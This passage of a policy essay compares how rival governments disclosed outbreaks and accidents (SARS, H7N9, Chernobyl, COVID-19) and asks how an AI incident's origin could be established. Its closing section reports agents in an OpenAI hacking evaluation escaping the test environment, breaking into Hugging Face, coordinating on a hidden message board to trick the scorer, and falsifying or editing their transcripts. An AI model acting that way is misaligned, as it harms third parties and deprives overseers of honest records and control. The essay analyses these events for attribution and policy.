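The United States has now recalled its staff from WHO's offices, left the technical working groups and ended or suspended hundreds of joint activities. Experts warn that this will weaken disease tracking and the matching of vaccines to circulating strains, according to Outlook India's *US Completes Withdrawal From World Health Organization* (2026). The government plans to replace some of the work with direct agreements with other countries, according to AABB's *US Completes Withdrawal From WHO* (2026). Such agreements might work well with allies, but they are a poor substitute if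 the next outbreak begins in China, because in February 2020 American experts could enter the country to study the outbreak only as members of a WHO mission.

The quarrel with China may not have caused the US withdrawal from WHO. The pandemic comes first among the official reasons, and Chinese influence is a constant complaint. But the first Trump administration also withdrew the US from UNESCO, the UN Human Rights Council and the Paris climate agreement, none of which had anything to do with Wuhan. The quarrel at least made leaving WHO much easier to defend at home.

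### Joint research

Scientists in the two countries worked together more closely on the virus in the early months of the pandemic, even as relations between their governments worsened. *Consolidation in a Crisis* (Fry, Cai and colleagues, 2020) compared coronavirus papers from before the pandemic with those from its first months. Papers with both Chinese and American authors rose from 3.6% of the world total to 4.9%, even though research teams generally became smaller and involved fewer countries. *Scientific globalism during a global crisis* (Lee and Haupt, 2021) also found that countries increased their share of international collaboration during the pandemic, despite the political climate.

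Some of the work needed cooperation in treating patients. In February 2020, doctors in Wuhan began testing remdesivir, an antiviral drug supplied by the American company Gilead. They enrolled 237 patients, fewer than planned because the city's outbreak was ending, and found no clear benefit. Doctors elsewhere had the result by the end of April.

The decline came later and affected science as a whole. The number of researchers listing both Chinese and American addresses on their papers fell by more than 20% in three years, according to a May 2022 analysis in *Nature*. The number of papers written jointly by researchers from the two countries fell in 2021, after decades of growth.

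Much of this would probably have happened without the virus. In 2018 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) began investigating scientists for undisclosed foreign ties, and the Justice Department started the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that led to charges against several academics. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) covers more than 113,000 American scientists between 2010 and 2021. After the investigations began, those who had worked with colleagues in China became less productive than those who had worked with colleagues in other countries, particularly when the measure of productivity included the impact of their papers. From 2020 until early 2023, China's closed borders also kept scientists apart, and that effect is hard to separate from the effect of politics.

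One loss followed directly from the accusations. In April 2020, a week after Trump promised to end it, the NIH cancelled a grant to the EcoHealth Alliance for research on bat coronaviruses with the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The NIH later restored the grant but excluded the work in China. This ended one of the few arrangements that gave American scientists regular contact with the laboratory whose records their government most wanted to see, though people who suspect the institute of causing the pandemic will see it as a sensible precaution.

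### Vaccines and masks

The most valuable cooperation, the sharing of the virus's genome, took place before the accusations began. Moderna and the NIH settled the design of their vaccine on 13 January 2020, two days after Zhang's team released the genome, and the first volunteer received a dose on 16 March. That same day, Trump began to write "Chinese virus", and the German company BioNTech announced a partnership with Fosun, a drug company in Shanghai, to develop its vaccine for China. The next day, BioNTech announced a separate partnership with Pfizer in New York. Watson and colleagues (2022) estimated in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases* that all COVID-19 vaccines together prevented 19.8 million deaths in 185 countries during their first year of use. That figure comes from a model and excludes China, but even if it is several times too high, the dispute did not stop the measure that saved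 the most lives.

Politics limited which vaccines people could use. China never approved the BioNTech vaccine for general use on the mainland, although Fosun supplied it to Hong Kong. This may have mattered less than critics think, because in Hong Kong three doses of either BioNTech's or Sinovac's vaccine gave older people about 98% protection against severe disease. The larger problem when China lifted its controls in December 2022 was that only about 40% of people over 80 had received a third dose of any vaccine.

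Medical goods moved in both directions too. In early February 2020 the US State Department helped fly nearly 18 tons of donated masks, gowns and other supplies to China. By late March the United States was running short. The first flight of a US government airlift landed in New York from Shanghai on 29 March, carrying 130,000 high-grade masks, about 1.8 million surgical masks and gowns, and 10 million gloves. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said on 24 May that his country had exported more than 12 billion masks to the United States, about 40 for each American. That is the Chinese government's own count, and the exports were mostly sales. Missouri later sued over China's purchase of about two billion masks from abroad in January and February, but China bought them before the two governments began accusing each other.

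Sharing the genome and shipping masks did not require the two governments to keep working together, but help after an AI incident may. Once the genome was on a public website, anyone could use it without asking China again, and a shipment of masks needed only a buyer, a seller and permission to land. Containing a rogue AI might take days of continuous exchange between people who each know only part of what is happening, and a political quarrel could interrupt that far more easily.

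### What the studies of deaths measure

*Effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions to contain COVID-19 in China* (Lai, Ruktanonchai and colleagues, 2020) uses a model to estimate that China would have had 66% fewer cases by the end of February if it had introduced its travel restrictions, isolation of patients and other controls one week earlier. Introducing them two weeks earlier would have cut cases by 86%, and three weeks earlier by 95%. *Differential effects of intervention timing on COVID-19 spread in the United States* (Pei, Kandula and Shaman, 2020) estimates that acting one week earlier in March would have prevented more than 30,000 of the US deaths recorded by 3 May.

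The first of these studies is about delay in China and the second is about delay in the United States. Neither covers what would have happened if the two governments had treated each other differently, and no one seems to have tried to estimate how many people died because of the quarrel. Such a study would be difficult to design because there was only one pandemic and one pair of rivals. The accusations also grew worse as deaths rose, so a simple correlation would confuse cause and effect.

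The official accusations began in March, when the virus had already reached more than 100 countries, so they could not have caused its spread beyond Wuhan. Older rivalry might have led to deaths earlier by making Beijing less willing to accept American experts in January, although Beijing was also withholding information from WHO and its own public.

South Korea confirmed its first case on 20 January 2020, at almost the same time as the United States, and had no better access to Chinese data. By the end of the year, about 900 South Koreans had died, or 18 per million people, compared with about 350,000 Americans, or more than 1,000 per million. Policy may not explain the whole gap, since South Korea also had controllable borders and recent experience of MERS. But the gap is so large that what a country did with the information it had must have mattered much more, by then, than US–China relations.

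The dispute is more likely to have caused deaths through its effects on vaccination. On 1 September 2020 the White House said it would not join COVAX, the international scheme to buy vaccines for poorer countries, because it would not be constrained by organizations influenced by WHO and China. China joined in October, and the United States joined under Biden the following January. COVAX then fell far short of its 2021 target, but an earlier American commitment might not have produced many more doses, because rich countries had bought most of the early supply and India had halted exports. Any deaths from the Pentagon's campaign against Chinese vaccines would be a direct result of the rivalry, but nobody has counted them.

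### The rules written afterwards

The damage to preparedness is easier to see, because the United States has stayed out of the two main agreements that came out of the pandemic. In January 2022 it had proposed broad changes to the International Health Regulations. Governments then put forward more than 300 amendments and in June 2024 adopted a much smaller set. These create a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and require each state to name an authority responsible for carrying out the rules. They also commit WHO to promoting fair access to vaccines and medicines, and set up a committee to help states comply. The committee can't penalise anyone, though the United States and the European Union had wanted something stricter.

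The United States rejected the amendments on 18 July 2025, two months before they took effect. In a joint statement published by HHS, Kennedy and Rubio argued that the amendments give WHO undue influence over American health policy and do too little about its susceptibility to political pressure, most notably from China. The first objection is hard to reconcile with the text, under which WHO still cannot enter a country or demand its data. The second is stronger, because WHO could not have used the amendments to obtain the records of the first patients in Wuhan.

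Ten other states rejected the amendments, seven of them only until their parliaments could approve them, but China did not reject them. Kennedy and Rubio said the changes would have bound the United States even after it left WHO, which implies that it is still subject to the older version. So the two countries now appear to be subject to different versions of the rules they accuse each other of breaking.

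The other agreement is the WHO Pandemic Agreement, a legally binding treaty that the World Health Assembly adopted on 20 May 2025. It cannot open for signature until governments finish an annex on sharing pathogens. Under the annex, countries would quickly hand over samples and genetic sequences of dangerous germs, and in return receive a share of the vaccines, tests and treatments that others develop from them. Negotiators missed their first deadline, the Assembly of May 2026, and extended the talks. Reuters (2026) reported that the delay cast doubt on when the treaty could take effect. In September, negotiators were still discussing which germs the system should cover and which laboratories and databases should take part, according to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026).

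In November, after two weeks of talks in Geneva, Brazil's ambassador, Tovar da Silva Nunes, described considerable progress on both parts of the deal, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). The negotiators now aim to finish the annex in time for the May 2027 Assembly, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

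The main reason for the delay is that developing countries want firm guarantees of vaccines in exchange for their samples, and richer countries, mostly European, are reluctant to give them. The quarrel between Washington and Beijing matters less, but the United States has still made its opposition clear. On 12 October 2026 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration on pandemics by 153 votes to three, with the United States, Argentina and Israel against. An American representative had earlier objected to the declaration's references to the annex talks, among other things, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts pandemic declaration, but not by consensus* (2026).

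If the annex takes effect, it should make early reporting more attractive by raising the value of help (A) in the earlier rule for when a state reports an outbreak. It would leave liability (L) unchanged, so a government that feared blame for an outbreak would still have that reason not to share its samples abroad. The United States would also be outside the system meant to persuade such a government to share them.

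## When rivals did share information about outbreaks and accidents

COVID-19 alone can't show how rivals usually behave. China hid an epidemic for months in 2003, but in 2004 it let foreign investigators into a Beijing laboratory about a week after reporting an outbreak there, and in 2013 it published the genome of a new flu virus on the day it announced the first cases. The Soviet Union's handling of the Chernobyl nuclear accident is a case from a more hostile relationship. Comparing these cases gives some idea of what makes a government tell its rivals about an outbreak or accident.

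### SARS, and an accident that China admitted

In January 2003 a team of experts investigated an unusual pneumonia in Guangdong, in southern China, and concluded that a virus had probably caused it. They recommended a system for reporting cases, but their report was "top secret" and nobody acted on it over the Lunar New Year holiday. Chinese law at the time treated any outbreak as a state secret until the health ministry announced it, according to *From SARS to 2019-Coronavirus (nCoV)* (2020), RAND researcher Bouey's testimony to Congress.

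Guangdong's officials spoke publicly about the SARS outbreak on 11 February, after text messages about a deadly flu had sent people rushing to pharmacies. WHO received its first official report the same day. Ten days later, a doctor from Guangdong infected at least 12 people at a Hong Kong hotel, and travellers carried the disease to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada, according to WHO's *Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS)* (2003). China did not let a WHO team into Guangdong until 2 April.

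Officials were still giving false numbers for Beijing that month. On 9 April Ma Xiaowei, then a vice-minister of health, told reporters that the city had 22 cases and that the figure was correct. (Ma was running the National Health Commission when COVID-19 appeared.) The same day Jiang Yanyong, a retired military doctor, said publicly that three military hospitals had at least 120, according to the Hoover Institution. Jiang and WHO's own experts had discredited the official figures by the time the government corrected them. On 20 April it raised Beijing's count from 37 to 339 and removed the health minister and the city's mayor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China Admits SARS Outbreak Far Worse, Fires 2 Key Officials*.

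China and the United States began cooperating closely after this reversal. President Bush offered help to President Hu Jintao by phone on 27 April, and nine days later the two health ministers agreed to plan joint training, better Chinese laboratories and more American health staff in China, according to Washington File's *U.S., China to Increase Collaboration on Infectious Diseases* (2003). A 2005 memorandum provided for joint response teams, specimen exchanges and a meeting of the two ministers every two years, according to Infection Control Today's *HHS and People's Republic of China Partner to Combat Infectious Diseases* (2005). Even the conservative Heritage Foundation wanted closer contact. Its *An American Response to China's SARS Failures* proposed placing US CDC staff in the Beijing embassy, though it also proposed suspending inessential official travel to China until China gave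 a full account of the epidemic.

An accident first tested the new openness in spring 2004, when two researchers at the National Institute of Virology in Beijing caught SARS in an outbreak that spread to nine people and killed one. The first researcher fell ill in late March, and the first public report came on 22 April. A joint team from WHO and China entered the institute on 30 April, according to WHO's *Disease Outbreak News* (2004). Infection Control Today's *Investigation into China's Recent SARS Outbreak Yields Important Lessons* reports that WHO concluded the institute was the most likely source and that two more of its workers had probably caught the virus in February, although WHO had not received all the details. In mid-May the investigators still could not explain how the infections had begun, according to CIDRAP News' *WHO says SARS outbreak is contained, but cause still unclear*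 (2004). On 1 July China's vice-premier nevertheless held five senior officials of the Chinese CDC responsible, including its director, China Daily (2004) reported.

The Chinese government has admitted a research-related incident in its own capital, before anyone fully understood the cause. The stakes were low compared with those of COVID-19. Every known patient was in China, the outbreak was over within weeks, and the government could present the punishments as proof that it had learned from the previous year. The case does not show that Beijing would have admitted a leak that had started a pandemic, but it is evidence against the idea that China conceals every laboratory accident.

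### Two new flu viruses

The US CDC confirmed the first case of a new H1N1 flu, popularly called swine flu, on 15 April 2009. It held its first full press briefing on 23 April and published the virus's genetic sequence the next day, according to *U.S.-China Relations in the Age of COVID-19* (Hong, Gupta and colleagues, 2020), a report from a Washington institute that a Chinese foundation funds. The sequence allowed China's national flu centre to make test kits quickly, and the two countries' disease-control agencies set up regular conference calls. China later became the first country to mass-produce a vaccine.

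Nobody knew at the time where this virus had come from (scientists traced it to pigs in Mexico only in 2016), and China responded to the openness about it by banning pork from Mexico and several American states. The US CDC published a sequence nine days after confirming a case. In January 2020, ten days passed between a Chinese government laboratory first obtaining a full genome and the government releasing one, a delay that drew complaints. The two intervals start at different points, so the comparison is rough, but ten days is not scandalous in itself. The order forbidding laboratories to publish and the silence about human spread are much harder to excuse.

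Four years later a new flu virus, H7N9, appeared in China, where people caught it mainly from live poultry. A father and son in Shanghai fell ill on 19 February 2013, and doctors quickly alerted the health authorities. China notified WHO on 31 March and posted the full genomes from the first three patients the same day, according to WHO (2013). On 8 April it sent live virus to five WHO flu centres abroad and to institutions in Britain and Hong Kong, according to China CDC's *China shared Human Avian Influenza A(H7N9) Virus Strains with WHO* (2013). Later that month an American joined an international mission to Beijing and Shanghai. Two US CDC epidemiologists also joined their Chinese colleagues, and two senior Chinese flu scientists spent three months at the US CDC.

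In 2013, China took 40 days from the first illness to announce H7N9, longer than the roughly 23 days it took to announce the pneumonia in Wuhan in 2019. Most of the 40 days passed before the national flu centre had a sample to test. According to *A ten-year China-US laboratory collaboration* (Shu, Song and colleagues, 2019), the centre then identified the virus in one to three days and reported it within a week. The 2013 delay was therefore mostly in discovering the virus, whereas in January 2020 the government withheld information it already had.

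The joint work after SARS probably helped. Shu and colleagues, who work at the two agencies and WHO and so have some interest in judging that work favourably, describe how American money and training supported a network that grew from 8 flu laboratories to 408. More than 2,500 Chinese health workers received training. In 2010 China's flu centre became one of six WHO reference centres, which routinely exchange viruses. In 2013 local laboratories knew where to send a flu virus they couldn't identify, and the scientists who received it knew whom to tell abroad. Coronaviruses had no comparable network in 2020, so sharing depended on the health ministry, which chose secrecy.

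It was also easier for China to be honest about H7N9 because the virus hardly ever passed from person to person. Shanghai closed its live poultry markets on 6 April, and by late that month the city had no known patients who had fallen ill after the 13th. China did not have to lock down a city, and other countries had little reason to bar its travellers. The published genomes and the shipments of virus are better evidence of China's openness than the praise from WHO's mission, because WHO also praised China's openness in January 2020.

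### Working together on Ebola

The Ebola epidemic began in Guinea in December 2013, so neither the United States nor China was responsible for reporting its outbreak. Guinea notified WHO in March 2014, within days of a laboratory identifying the virus. China sent about 1,200 doctors, public health experts and military medics to West Africa, and built a high-security laboratory there within six months. American aid exceeded $1 billion. Bouey writes that the two countries' teams cooperated in West Africa in some cases. In June 2015 the US National Institutes of Health hosted a joint symposium on Ebola and health security.

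Scientists suspected that the first patient in the Ebola epidemic caught the virus from bats, but they never proved it. This uncertainty didn't harm relations between Washington and Beijing, since neither could plausibly blame the other. The two governments were able to cooperate against a shared threat as recently as 2015, but we can't infer from this whether either would have been open about an epidemic that began at home.

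### Withheld samples and an emptier office

By 2018 much of this cooperation had broken down. H7N9 had evolved into a form that was deadly to poultry, and about 40% of the people known to have caught the virus had died. As of August 2018, China had refused for over a year to send the United States samples that vaccine developers needed, according to Baumgaertner (2018), in *China Has Withheld Samples of a Dangerous Flu Virus*. The refusals therefore apparently began before the two countries started raising tariffs on each other, though some American scientists feared that the trade dispute would make such exchanges harder. The United States may not have been the main target, since Britain had also asked for a sample and got none, with "safety considerations" given as the reason, according to Poultry World's *China ‘withholding’ H7N9 virus sample* (2018).

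The agencies that had readily exchanged H7N9 samples in 2013 later stopped, even though the virus's origin was known and they still had staff in each other's offices.

The US CDC then cut its staff in China from 47 to 14, according to Reuters' *US slashed CDC staff inside China prior to coronavirus outbreak*. The number of Americans fell from eight to three, and the other posts lost were held by Chinese employees, many with medical training. The timing isn't entirely clear, because Reuters measured the fall from January 2017, while Greenberg (2020), in *Under Donald Trump, key CDC US staff in China fell to 0*, found that the agency still listed 47 staff in March 2019. The largest single cut was to an HIV programme, which would have been of little use in Wuhan. But the programme that trained Chinese "disease detectives" and watched for new infections lost all four of its Americans and half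 of its ten Chinese staff.

One of the Americans who left was an epidemiologist embedded in the Chinese CDC, who departed in July 2019, according to Reuters' *Trump administration axed CDC expert job in China months before coronavirus outbreak*. President Trump called the story "100 percent wrong". The US CDC acknowledged that it had cut the post. It said that China's technical ability was now excellent and that the cuts had not hampered its response to the virus. Money was another reason. Congress had given the agency about $600 million for work abroad after the Ebola epidemic, but that ran out in 2019, and China was not among the ten countries where the agency planned to continue. The National Science Foundation also closed its Beijing office in 2018, and USAID closed its office there in 2019.

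China had also made contact harder. Bouey notes that from January 2017 it required foreign researchers to affiliate with a Chinese partner that would report on them to the security services. USAID cited its shrinking access to Chinese officials as one reason for leaving.

Former US CDC staff disagree about whether a full office would have made a difference in January 2020. Tom Frieden, a former director, thought it might have given Washington information earlier. Scott McNabb, a former epidemiologist, told Reuters that "the problem was China, not that we didn't have CDC people in China."

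The chronology of the outbreak mostly supports McNabb. Even Gao Fu, the head of the Chinese CDC, learned of the cases from social media, so an American working in the agency's Beijing headquarters would hardly have known sooner. That person would have had the best chance to help after 6 January, when they might have heard about the agency's internal alert from friends among the investigators, some of whom the programme had trained, and told Atlanta. But if reports of Gao's 8 January phone call are right, the director of the US CDC soon had the most important fact anyway. An office with more staff would probably have improved what Washington knew in mid-January, but there is little reason to think it would have changed what China published or how the United States prepared.

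### Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government did not tell other countries. Two days later, workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden detected unusually high radiation. Swedish officials traced it to the Soviet Union and demanded an explanation. The Soviet government admitted the accident that evening but played down its severity. It declined help from the American government, though it let in Robert Gale, a bone-marrow specialist from California, to treat the injured.

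The Soviet government denied the truth about the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak for 13 years. It could not do the same with Chernobyl because the fallout drifted over other countries, which could measure it. Once the accident was public, Moscow also had something to gain by explaining it, since the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, was promising greater openness. In late August, Soviet scientists gave foreign experts in Vienna a long and surprisingly frank account. Even then, they put most of the blame on the reactor's operators and said much less about flaws in its design.

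Governments adopted two treaties on 26 September, five months after the Chernobyl explosion. One requires a state to notify others at once of a nuclear accident that might affect them, and to give its time and exact location. The other sets out how states can ask for and give help. Governments moved this quickly largely because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already existed. Both the United States and the Soviet Union had belonged to it for decades, and it had staff who could draft a treaty and reactor experts whom both blocs trusted. Chernobyl met nearly all of the five conditions that tend to help a crisis produce an agreement.

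The treaties also avoided the subjects most likely to divide the two blocs. The duty to notify does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, although the nuclear powers said they would report these voluntarily. It also does not settle who pays for the damage, and no government formally claimed compensation from the Soviet Union for the fallout.

However, Moscow had not warned anyone in April despite joint membership of the IAEA, and the notification treaty has not fully solved that problem either. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, at levels too low to be dangerous. Most outside scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel. Russia denied that the plant was responsible, and no state has ever reported an accident as the source.

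### Which explanation fits

Governments were more open in some of these cases than in others, possibly because the origin was clear, officials already had working contacts, relations were better, or the government had less to lose by telling the truth. The potential losses include legal liability, lost trade and embarrassment at home.

| Case | Time before disclosure | Was the origin clear at the time? | Contacts beforehand | Relations between the rivals | Cost of disclosure |
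|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Two days, after Sweden detected fallout | Yes | Through the IAEA | Hostile, but improving | High |
| SARS, 2003 | 87 days from first illness; over five months for the true extent | No | Mainly on flu | Fairly good | High |
| Beijing laboratory, 2004 | About four weeks from first illness | Largely | Growing | Fairly good | Moderate |
| H1N1 flu, 2009 (US reporting) | About a week from confirmation | No | Close | Fairly good | Moderate |
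| H7N9 flu, 2013 | 40 days from first illness; genomes the same day | Not at first | Close | Fairly good | Low |
| Ebola, 2014 | Neither rival had to report | Partly | Close | Fairly good | None |
| H7N9 samples, 2017–18 | Over a year without samples | Yes | Close | Worsening | Low |
| COVID-19, 2019–20 | About 23 days from first illness; genome 12 days later | No | Weakened | Poor | High |

Whether the origin was clear explains very little about whether countries shared information. Moscow knew the radiation was coming from Chernobyl and kept quiet. The US CDC published the H1N1 virus's gene sequences years before anyone knew its source, and China posted the H7N9 genomes before investigators had identified poultry markets as the likely source.

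Better relations explain somewhat more. The four most encouraging cases date from 2004 to 2014, when Washington and Beijing got on fairly well, and the sharing of samples stopped as that period was ending. But SARS began in the same period, and China hid it. The Soviet Union and the United States also agreed on the two nuclear treaties while they had thousands of warheads aimed at each other.

Contacts seem to matter once a government has decided to be open. When China was willing to share H7N9, the flu network helped it release genomes on the first day and get live virus to Atlanta soon afterwards. After Chernobyl embarrassed the Soviet Union, the IAEA got two treaties agreed in five months. But contacts did not produce the decision to be open in 1986, in 2003 or over the H7N9 samples.

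The best predictor of openness in these cases is how much disclosure would hurt the government. In all three cases where it would have done serious harm, the government hid something important. In all but one of the others, the rivals were reasonably open. The exception is the flu samples, which China withheld even though sharing them would not obviously have embarrassed it. Formal liability was probably a small part of the harm governments feared. Chinese officials in 2003 and January 2020 seem to have worried much more about stability and their own careers than about foreign lawsuits. So a promise not to sue, which might be the easiest concession for a rival to offer, would remove only some of the reasons for silence.

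The cases also suggest that governments disclose damaging news when somebody else is about to reveal it. Swedish radiation readings forced Moscow to disclose in 1986, a retired doctor and WHO's experts forced Beijing to in 2003, and leaked notices did so again in December 2019. The simple reporting rule from the discussion of January 2020 would predict this, since a government gains less from silence when it expects exposure.

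Eight cases are far too few to support confident conclusions, particularly as one involves a different pair of rivals and two concern the same virus. In all four encouraging cases, contacts were good or growing, relations were fairly good, and the country sharing information had at most a moderate amount to lose, so those cases can't show which of the three factors mattered. The factors probably also affected one another. Good relations made it easier to place American staff in Beijing, and years of small exchanges may have improved relations. Learning from SARS may also explain some of the difference, because the memory of it was fresh in 2004 and had faded by 2020. The list also leaves out accidents that governments successfully concealed, which makes disclosure look more common than it is.

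Still, the pattern only partly supports the preparedness reading. Preparation worked well for H7N9, but both sides had practised for that danger and China could report it with little harm to itself. Admitting a serious AI incident would probably do much more harm to the developer and its government, so the incident would look more like Chernobyl or COVID-19. Contacts might still speed up help once the incident was known. For it to become known sooner, the two governments would probably also need to make admission less damaging, or be able to detect each other's accidents as Sweden detected Chernobyl.

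## Whether the origin of an AI incident would be easier to establish

An AI incident that crossed a border would leave traces in other countries, as Chernobyl did, and its developer might hold better records of the cause than anyone in Wuhan has released. So its source should usually be easier to find than that of COVID-19. But proving the source to a rival government may be no easier, because the company responsible would hold most of the good evidence.

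### What each kind of event leaves behind

A virus leaves complete copies of itself in every patient, so laboratories outside China could read the genome from their own patients and compare it with the Chinese sequences. An AI agent usually leaves only traces of what it did. The weights of the model behind it, a very large file of numbers, stay on the computers where the model runs. A hospital could list the files that an agent had opened on its network, but it could not examine the weights as laboratories examined the genome.

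An AI developer may have far more evidence of an incident's origin than investigators have had for COVID-19. It can keep transcripts of each agent's instructions, actions and step-by-step reasoning, along with dated copies of the model. It can also run the model again on the same task to see whether it behaves the same way, which investigators can't do with the start of the pandemic.

| | Outbreak like COVID-19 | AI incident |
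|---|---|---|
| What a victim can collect alone | Full genomes, patient records | Logs of the intruder's actions on its own computers |
| What only the source holds | Laboratory records, stored samples, files on the first patients | Transcripts, instructions, model weights |
| How quickly it can disappear | Traces in a market within days or weeks; frozen samples last for years | Temporary servers within minutes; logs whenever their owner deletes them |
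| How easily someone can alter it | Records easily, physical samples less so | Easily, unless somebody else has a copy |
| What a rival can check | Genomes from its own patients | Logs from its own networks |

Cleaning up after a disease outbreak or an AI incident can destroy evidence. Wuhan's authorities cleaned the Huanan market, and in early July 2026 OpenAI rebuilt an internal software service that its agents had been misusing, which wiped the message board they had set up there. But OpenAI had first saved the old service's storage, which isn't possible with a physical market. A developer could also publish a digital fingerprint of its records on the first day, which is a short code calculated from a file that doesn't reveal the contents but no longer matches if someone changes them. The fingerprint would expose later tampering, but not records that were false from the start.

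All of this depends on a developer having records. Anyone can download an open model and run it on rented computers in a third country, and then no developer keeps a transcript. Investigators may be able to trace an attack only to a hosting company that has nothing but a false name for its customer, in a country that doesn't want to help Washington or Beijing. Secrecy about capabilities makes the search harder, because investigators can't easily match an attack to a model they have never heard of, and a government may be reluctant to say what its companies' unreleased models can do.

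### How the source became known in July 2026

The intrusion into Hugging Face is the best real test of this question so far. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off, when agents got out of the test environment and reached the internet. The agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company said that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole attack, but that it did not know which model was used, or whether someone had bypassed a commercial model's safeguards or used an open model. It had a log of more than 17,000 events and had reported the break-in to law enforcement. Its chief executive, Delangue, later wrote that the company had suspected a leading AI laboratory because the attack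 was so sophisticated. Sophistication will be a weaker clue if many other models, including open ones, soon reach comparable abilities, as OpenAI expects in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its data were safe. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company began to discover its involvement two days later, when a security alert flagged agents breaking into its own research systems. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account with another company. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement on 21 July, eight days after the intrusion into Hugging Face ended.

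Eight days is extremely fast by the standards of COVID-19. The match was also convincing because it depended on records from both companies. A server name is a weak clue on its own, since an attacker can plant one to frame somebody else. Faking a match between the private records of two companies would be much harder, particularly when one of them had good reason to hope there was no match.

Luck helped in finding the source, however. OpenAI had most of the evidence all along but did not know it. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, security staff traced suspicious activity to the same hacking test and advised that it did not need to stop. The leaders who handled a more serious break-in on 5 July did not understand the message board's significance. The alert that led to the source concerned later activity inside OpenAI,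 so if the agents had stopped on 13 July, the source might have stayed unknown for much longer. Similarly, GenBank's staff had a nearly complete genome of the coronavirus without realising what it was.

Both companies were also American, and one was a customer of the other. If the victim had been a chain of hospitals in Shanghai, it would have had to show details of its stolen credentials to a foreign company that might have attacked it, and it would probably have asked officials in Beijing first. OpenAI's lawyers and the American government would also have had reasons to delay. The evidence would have been the same, but combining the hospitals' part with OpenAI's could easily have taken weeks.

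The attack became part of the debate over competition with China before its source was known. Hugging Face had turned to a Chinese open model because the safeguards on commercial models blocked its requests to analyse the attack. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, cited this as a reason not to restrict American models, according to Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026). His argument was about competition rather than blame for the attack. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), published the day before OpenAI came forward, treated the breach mainly as a sign that AI agents could now lead attacks themselves.

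### What outside investigators could check

OpenAI asked two independent groups to examine the agents' behaviour: METR, which evaluates advanced AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep such systems under control. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises. One of them, Greenblatt (2026), reports in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July and that about 700 joined the attack. Their most common reason was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. They had already found a way to cheat, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would reject answers obtained that way.

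The investigators read about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning. This is better access than WHO's team had in Wuhan, and a pathogen leaves no comparable record of reasoning.

But in more than 7% of the transcripts, an agent had deliberately made the record show a false result for something it did. All the false entries the investigators saw were obvious tests. Some agents also tried to edit their transcripts afterwards. Greenblatt and colleagues did not see any succeed, but a more capable system might. Officials can edit the records of an outbreak, but the virus can't. After an AI incident, both the company and the system under investigation might have tampered with the evidence.

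OpenAI also decided what the investigators could look into. Their agreement excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and the later break-in to its research systems. The investigators could not question the model responsible for about 95% of the activity, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. This was sensible for safety and preserved the evidence, but it meant that only OpenAI could examine the model. METR took no payment for the work and says that, except where it notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

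In the LessWrong comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, one reader objected to calling a study independent when the company can redact it and refuse to invite the investigators back. Others pointed out that the investigators had relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to read the transcripts, although agents running on a version of that model had taken part in the attack. In one case, an AI's summary failed to make clear that an agent had behaved deceptively, though the investigators found no specific evidence that this failure was intentional.

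The people who made these complaints had no particular reason to think that OpenAI was covering up for the American government. A Chinese official would be more suspicious, and could object, roughly as Washington did to the joint study in Wuhan, that the party under investigation chose the terms and supplied the data. METR has since argued that companies should log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the findings, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. This would help, but Beijing might not accept American researchers as independent.

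虎嗅网's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary published on a Chinese business website, similarly argues that inspectors and satellites can count nuclear warheads, but companies keep their models secret, so outsiders must rely on the party that had an AI accident to learn how serious it was. This is a little too pessimistic. Hugging Face could measure the damage to its own systems, and so could a Chinese victim. The argument does hold for the cause of an accident, which outsiders can hardly establish without the developer's records.

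### What naming the model would prove

Even a reliable match between an attack and a model would not show who had directed the model, if anyone had. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rival government initially sees a 20% chance of a state attack, a 60% chance of criminal misuse and a 20% chance of an accident or a rogue AI. Learning which model was responsible might change those probabilities very little.

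If the incident involved an open model that states, criminals and careless companies are all equally likely to use, identifying the model doesn't change the probability of each explanation. If it involved an unreleased model that only one company holds, a criminal attack becomes much less likely, since criminals would have had to steal the model. For example, such a model might be involved in 1% of criminal cases, compared with 50% of accidents. The chance of a state attack could rise or fall, depending on how often the rival thinks a state would use secret models held by that state's companies.

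| What the rival learns | State attack | Criminal misuse | Accident or rogue AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| An open model did it | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| An unreleased model did it, and 10% of state attacks would use one | 16% | 5% | 79% |
| An unreleased model did it, and 50% of state attacks would use one | 49% | 3% | 49% |

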